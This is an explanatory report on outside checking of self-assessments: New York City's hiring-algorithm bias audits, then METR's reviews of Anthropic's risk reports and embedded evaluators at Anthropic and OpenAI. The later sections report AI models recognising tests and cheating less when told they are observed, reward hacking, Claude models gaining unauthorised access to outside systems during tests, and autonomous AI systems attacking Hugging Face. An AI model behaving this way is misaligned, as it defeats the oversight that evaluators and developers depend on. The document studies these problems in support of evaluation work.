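impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

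US federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If a tool selected Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, the employer would satisfy this law by publishing the figure, although it might still be breaking other discrimination laws.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the department's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves the smallest groups with no published ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

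### Who hires the auditor, and who has the data

The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. The rule disqualifies anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the software vendor or has a financial interest in either. In practice, the audit fee does not count as a financial interest. The rule also does not stop an employer from replacing an auditor whose results it dislikes.

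Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other people working under the law. Many had audited companies that were already their clients, and two worried that the fee could compromise independence. Some also sold advice on managing data and AI, and two said this paid better than the audits. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department of the same company counted as independent.

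The auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds employers, but most employers lease their software from vendors, which often hold the records an auditor needs. Some vendors resisted sharing them, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". The rules do little to help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they leave the auditor to work out how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

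Some clients who got bad results insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data. Others had never recorded applicants' ethnicity or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the interviewees had little reason to invent stories that made their own trade look bad.

### Employers that posted nothing

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students covered 391 employers. The researchers confirmed that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. Most of the sampled employers were firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

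Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Some may use no hiring software, or give it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have ignored the law, or had an audit done and kept the results private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasons. The researchers therefore could not count the employers that should have posted audits. They call this situation "null compliance".

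Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Employers have a reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the auditors were giving their impressions and had not measured this.

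*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for employers from a larger collection. Of its 116 audits, published up to November 2024, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations), and a single low one is enough to put it among the 53 per cent.

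### Audits that measure too little

Impact ratios show only whether groups advance at similar rates, not whether the tool identifies people who can do the job or whether a gap between groups has a legitimate explanation. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its ratios would be close to 1, given enough applicants. The law also doesn't require results by age or disability, so an audit could miss a tool that marked down every applicant over 50.

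Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. One advances 50 men and 30 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. The other advances 50 of each, for a ratio of 1. In the pooled data, 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, for a ratio of 0.8. The pooled ratio hides the first employer's larger disparity, and a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

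Audits of scores have a similar weakness. They compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with many applicants may interview only the top tenth. Two groups can have the same share of people above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

The most common gap is missing information about applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left these people out. The researchers worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. The department's example has 250 such people. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would lie between these limits:

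lowest: 170 ÷ (390 + 250) = 26.6%

highest: (170 + 250) ÷ (390 + 250) = 65.6%

Dividing by the white selection rate of 51.7 per cent gives a ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the people with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that some employers and vendors presented as evidence of fairness.

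### Audits that are wrong

All of those weaknesses can occur in an honest audit that follows the rules, but some published audits also had unreliable numbers. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. An auditor may use "test data" when there are too few real records, and about 16 per cent of audit reports did so. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit will tend to make a tool look fair however it treats real people.

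Interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest other errors that a reader would not see. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the researchers say the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. One auditor said it would be easy to pick the rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results", but insisted their own firm would never do so.

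Nobody knows how many audits contain such errors, because New York has nothing like Gujarat's back-checks. A second auditor would need the applicants' records, and employers publish only totals. With those records, repeating a hiring audit should be easier than sampling a chimney again, because the records don't change.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

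The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that conducted a fifth of the audits in Gerchick's collection.) The Comptroller had in effect done a validation survey of a regulator. The result does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company could account for several. But the department had not used its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which makes it more likely that it missed real problems.

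All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that should have commissioned an audit but did not.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call had gone through, the department might not have received many complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them or how much the score counted.

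The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had done little to look for violations, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

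These promises could expose more of the faulty audits employers have posted. They will do much less about employers that haven't posted an audit, and they don't change how narrow an audit can be under the law.

### A more active city in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under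 the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

Sources disagree about how far the department can go in looking for missing audits. Wright and colleagues say Local Law 144 gives it no power to start its own investigations, but Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas in the department's consumer protection work. If that power extends to hiring software, the department could require an employer that has posted nothing to show which tools it uses and how much weight it gives their scores.

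## Anthropic's risk reports compared with METR's reviews

New York State's Comptroller judged the city's enforcement by reviewing the same companies' audits a second time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done something similar with the safety claims of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how dangerous its own models are. Since 2025, it has let METR see private material behind some of these reports and publish an opinion on them.

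In reviews from October 2025 and from March, May and November 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk was low. It also found a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", and a public claim that was worded more confidently than Anthropic's private estimate.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's first risk report covered two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as corrupting safety research, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low, though not quite negligible. It released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

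Anthropic argued that the models were unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide what they had done in such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. It also examined nine ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe and judged that each added little risk.

METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and could question staff. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on Claude models to make their written reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic monitors the reasoning that the models can write out before they answer for signs of trouble, and that reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what a model is doing if training rewards it for looking acceptable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic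 investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had only the published report could not have caught the mistake, because the evidence was inside the company.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview is weak evidence. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing effort had grown from one model to the next.

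An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, while the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the others before publication. The fixes improved the report, but they also mean that readers of the two published documents see about half as many objections as METR raised to the draft.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main concern was that Anthropic had relied too heavily on the absence of suspicious written reasoning, since a model might have a simple harmful tendency that never appears in its reasoning. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

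### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, just as death rates in American hospitals were slightly lower while inspectors were present. Anthropic relies heavily on an "alignment assessment", a set of tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 recognised these tests, because a model might do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

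By March 2026 this had become METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. In its review of the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

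Anthropic has since tried to measure the problem by having an investigator use tools that read a model's internal state. The investigator looks for signs that the model took a situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. That matters more than how often the signs appear, because a model that notices a test but behaves as usual does not distort the result.

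One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a change in this direction would make a safety test look too reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

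Independence does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises Anthropic's tests may recognise METR's too. Records of what models have done are a useful supplement to tests, and METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

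Anthropic, rather than METR, discovered the fourth incident, as a result of preparing for an outside reader. The incident happened before METR's March review of the same model, but it does not contradict what METR said then because it occurred in a test rather than in public use. It does show that how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

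In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report. One section covered the danger that AI could take over scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's models already scored near the top of most of its tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

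METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody expected it to happen.

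Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly said so.

| | Below 50% | Any other answer | Never answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | – |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
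| As Anthropic reported the result | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. Even if so, Anthropic should have treated the answer as missing rather than counting it as negative. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue. One answer in 16 makes little difference to the estimate of risk, but the error matters more as an example of how such reports can go wrong, because the word "none" was false and only someone with the private records could have known it.

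The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic went back to the employees whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could lower the apparent risk but were unlikely to raise it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. The survey's wording also favoured answers that implied less risk, since the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these faults minor and was more worried that employees cannot judge such things accurately, a doubt it had formed while running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

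Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research. But if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result, while people only chose which questions to pursue, research might still go much faster without being fully automated. METR thought this could lead to the same dangers. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other risky fields, such as biology. METR found this likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

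METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. This evidence came after Anthropic had released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time of release.

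METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as Anthropic had written it and one that allowed for expected corrections. It recommended the first, which showed the original mistakes. The process was slow. METR began its official review on 6 March and published in May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

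### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post for security specialists, the 186-page report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems.

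In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

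Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, and its belief that the true figure was probably lower also somewhat supports the wording. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic knew it was below two, when it privately thought it might be above. Anthropic should have disclosed this uncertainty, just as a factory that measured its smoke at 1.97 against a limit of 2 should disclose that its instruments are not very precise.

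The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These two judgments are consistent, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

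METR published its review on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic's report and almost four months after it had assessed the models. Outsiders who can confirm an early warning only four months later have little time to act on it, especially if progress is speeding up.

An outsider could have suspected this from published figures. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also doesn't measure the pace of progress, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

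### How fast the models were improving

METR's second publication on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dealt with the pace directly. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

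They measured progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks. The acceleration is a ratio of two rates:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before then

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's main result was 1.9, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave quite different ratios.

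| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, with private evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the larger uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Brinsa reports that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with a near tripling.

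A return to normal would also look like acceleration if Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow before October 2025. In the example above, an earlier rate of 12 points instead of 10 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. However, the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a single lucky jump a less likely explanation. The benchmarks are becoming too easy for Anthropic's models. They also cover only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so faster progress on them does not guarantee equally fast progress on open-ended work.

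METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 1.7. Both numbers are below two, so METR's central estimate for October is consistent with what Anthropic had said publicly about the effect of AI in August. The disagreement is about how much certainty the public wording conveyed.

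Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its own survey of AI users, published in May, supports that caution, because participants reported a median tripling of their speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR had doubts about even the lower figures.

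### What METR saw and could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where evidence was missing. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

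This was a change from 2025, when METR examined the redactions in the sabotage report and called them reasonable. Those were small, and few affected its conclusions. In November METR recorded Anthropic's reason for redacting, which was to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up, but did not endorse it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the material was commercially sensitive.

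The reason for the redactions has some merit, because if AI is progressing dangerously fast, publishing instructions for making it faster would work against safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which ones serve which purpose. One remedy would be to give a second qualified reader, perhaps a government body, the same access as METR, so that it could confirm or dispute METR's judgement without publishing the details. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

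Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, have already relied on METR's numbers. Before METR's study, the member who had led the group gave even odds that AI would match a company's best human researchers before 2029. After the study, everyone in the group expected this in 2027. They noted that this forecast depended on METR being right, which no one outside METR and Anthropic could fully check.

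### How much METR's agreement is worth

A defender of self-assessment can point out that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk each time, after seeing private material and despite being willing to criticise the company. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence against its own wording. A company determined to mislead would not have shown METR an estimate that undercut its public claim. Anthropic disclosed its uncertainty to METR, though not to its readers, whereas Boeing's representatives kept their doubts about MCAS from the government.

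A critic can reply that Anthropic's errors all made its models look safer or its case look stronger. It initially understated the training pressure on written reasoning, counted a missing answer as a negative one, and reported a borderline estimate as clearly below two. Careless but honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way. The pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a reviewer looking for overconfidence will tend to find more of it than of excessive caution. But one would still expect it from a company that wants to release its product, even if no one there intends to deceive.

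The two positions can be reconciled, because a weak argument can still have a correct conclusion when the danger is small. In both its first and its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because the model under review had limited capabilities. As models become more capable, there will be less room for errors of this size. The absence of a catastrophe would not show who judged the risk well, because a catastrophe would be unlikely whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

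The sample is also tiny, with one developer, one reviewer and a handful of reports. METR mostly examined evidence that Anthropic had gathered, whereas the state inspectors who checked American hospitals did their own inspections. During the November study, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR ran some tests of its own for an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, but says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026).

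METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for this work, though the company gives it free use of its models. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its criticisms suggest that this pressure has not silenced it, but nobody can know what it might have written if its access were guaranteed.

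Every review also needed Anthropic's consent. A developer that expected a damaging review could decline one, so Anthropic's results may make the industry as a whole look better than it is. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over how Anthropic is run, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review and of a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, who assessed the August report's section on misbehaving models using the report alone. Anthropic removed nothing from either review, but in November, when METR had far more access, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered.

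## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's autumn study of Anthropic was an early example of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, data or staff. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such assessors "employee-like" access. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but on narrower terms.

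Evaluators' position has improved considerably in a year. As recently as late 2025, OpenAI's contracts required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. But Anthropic and OpenAI each still decide which evaluators to invite, and no law requires either company to keep them.

### What prompted the pledges

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details shook the AI field and drew public attention to catastrophic risks. METR investigated the incident and published a report in August.

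In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He wanted each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. He immediately committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

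Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because it does not include employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements probably fulfill the Accord but clearly do not fulfill the pledge.

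### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late misses some of the worst dangers. A company uses new models internally long before it sells them, and a model with harmful goals could do damage during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider can't judge those by testing the model alone. Models may also recognise the tests.

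Apollo says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this and stood to gain from the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### The terms compared

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four arrangements at OpenAI. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

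| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which must also approve the individual staff |
| Size and duration | Six people, with access that Amodei described as ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
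| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on models it uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions and refused statements affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

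Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described the terms of its work in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

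The ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argued for embedding partly on the grounds that models can do harm before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed it, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful because the committee sits above OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

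Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may be sensible if a report reveals a security flaw that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but reports on AI models become outdated quickly.

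Payment is a smaller problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor some compensation and never to make it depend on the results. Some assessors declined it.

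### The other evaluators

METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR would set its own priorities within that run and could examine checkpoints, training records and monitoring data. In the second, METR would test OpenAI's monitoring, following a similar earlier exercise.

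Goodfire's role is further from independent evaluation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would be awkward for Goodfire to criticise a company that may one day buy it.

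At Anthropic, METR works alongside the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October was for METR's team. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic is in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

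### Approved contacts and missing conversations

Colleagues in large organisations tell each other things that never reach an official document. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches them.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report the remark.

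This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an offhand remark may be wrong. The approval requirement is harder to defend. At Boeing, the people with doubts about MCAS were engineers, and some worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. An OpenAI engineer with a similar doubt may not want the company to know they talked to an evaluator.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both descriptions may be accurate,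 but the arrangement is not what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### The companies' reasons for limits

Anthropic's first argument for embedding evaluators is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic argues that evaluators inside the company can see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions, even if they can publish less of the detail.

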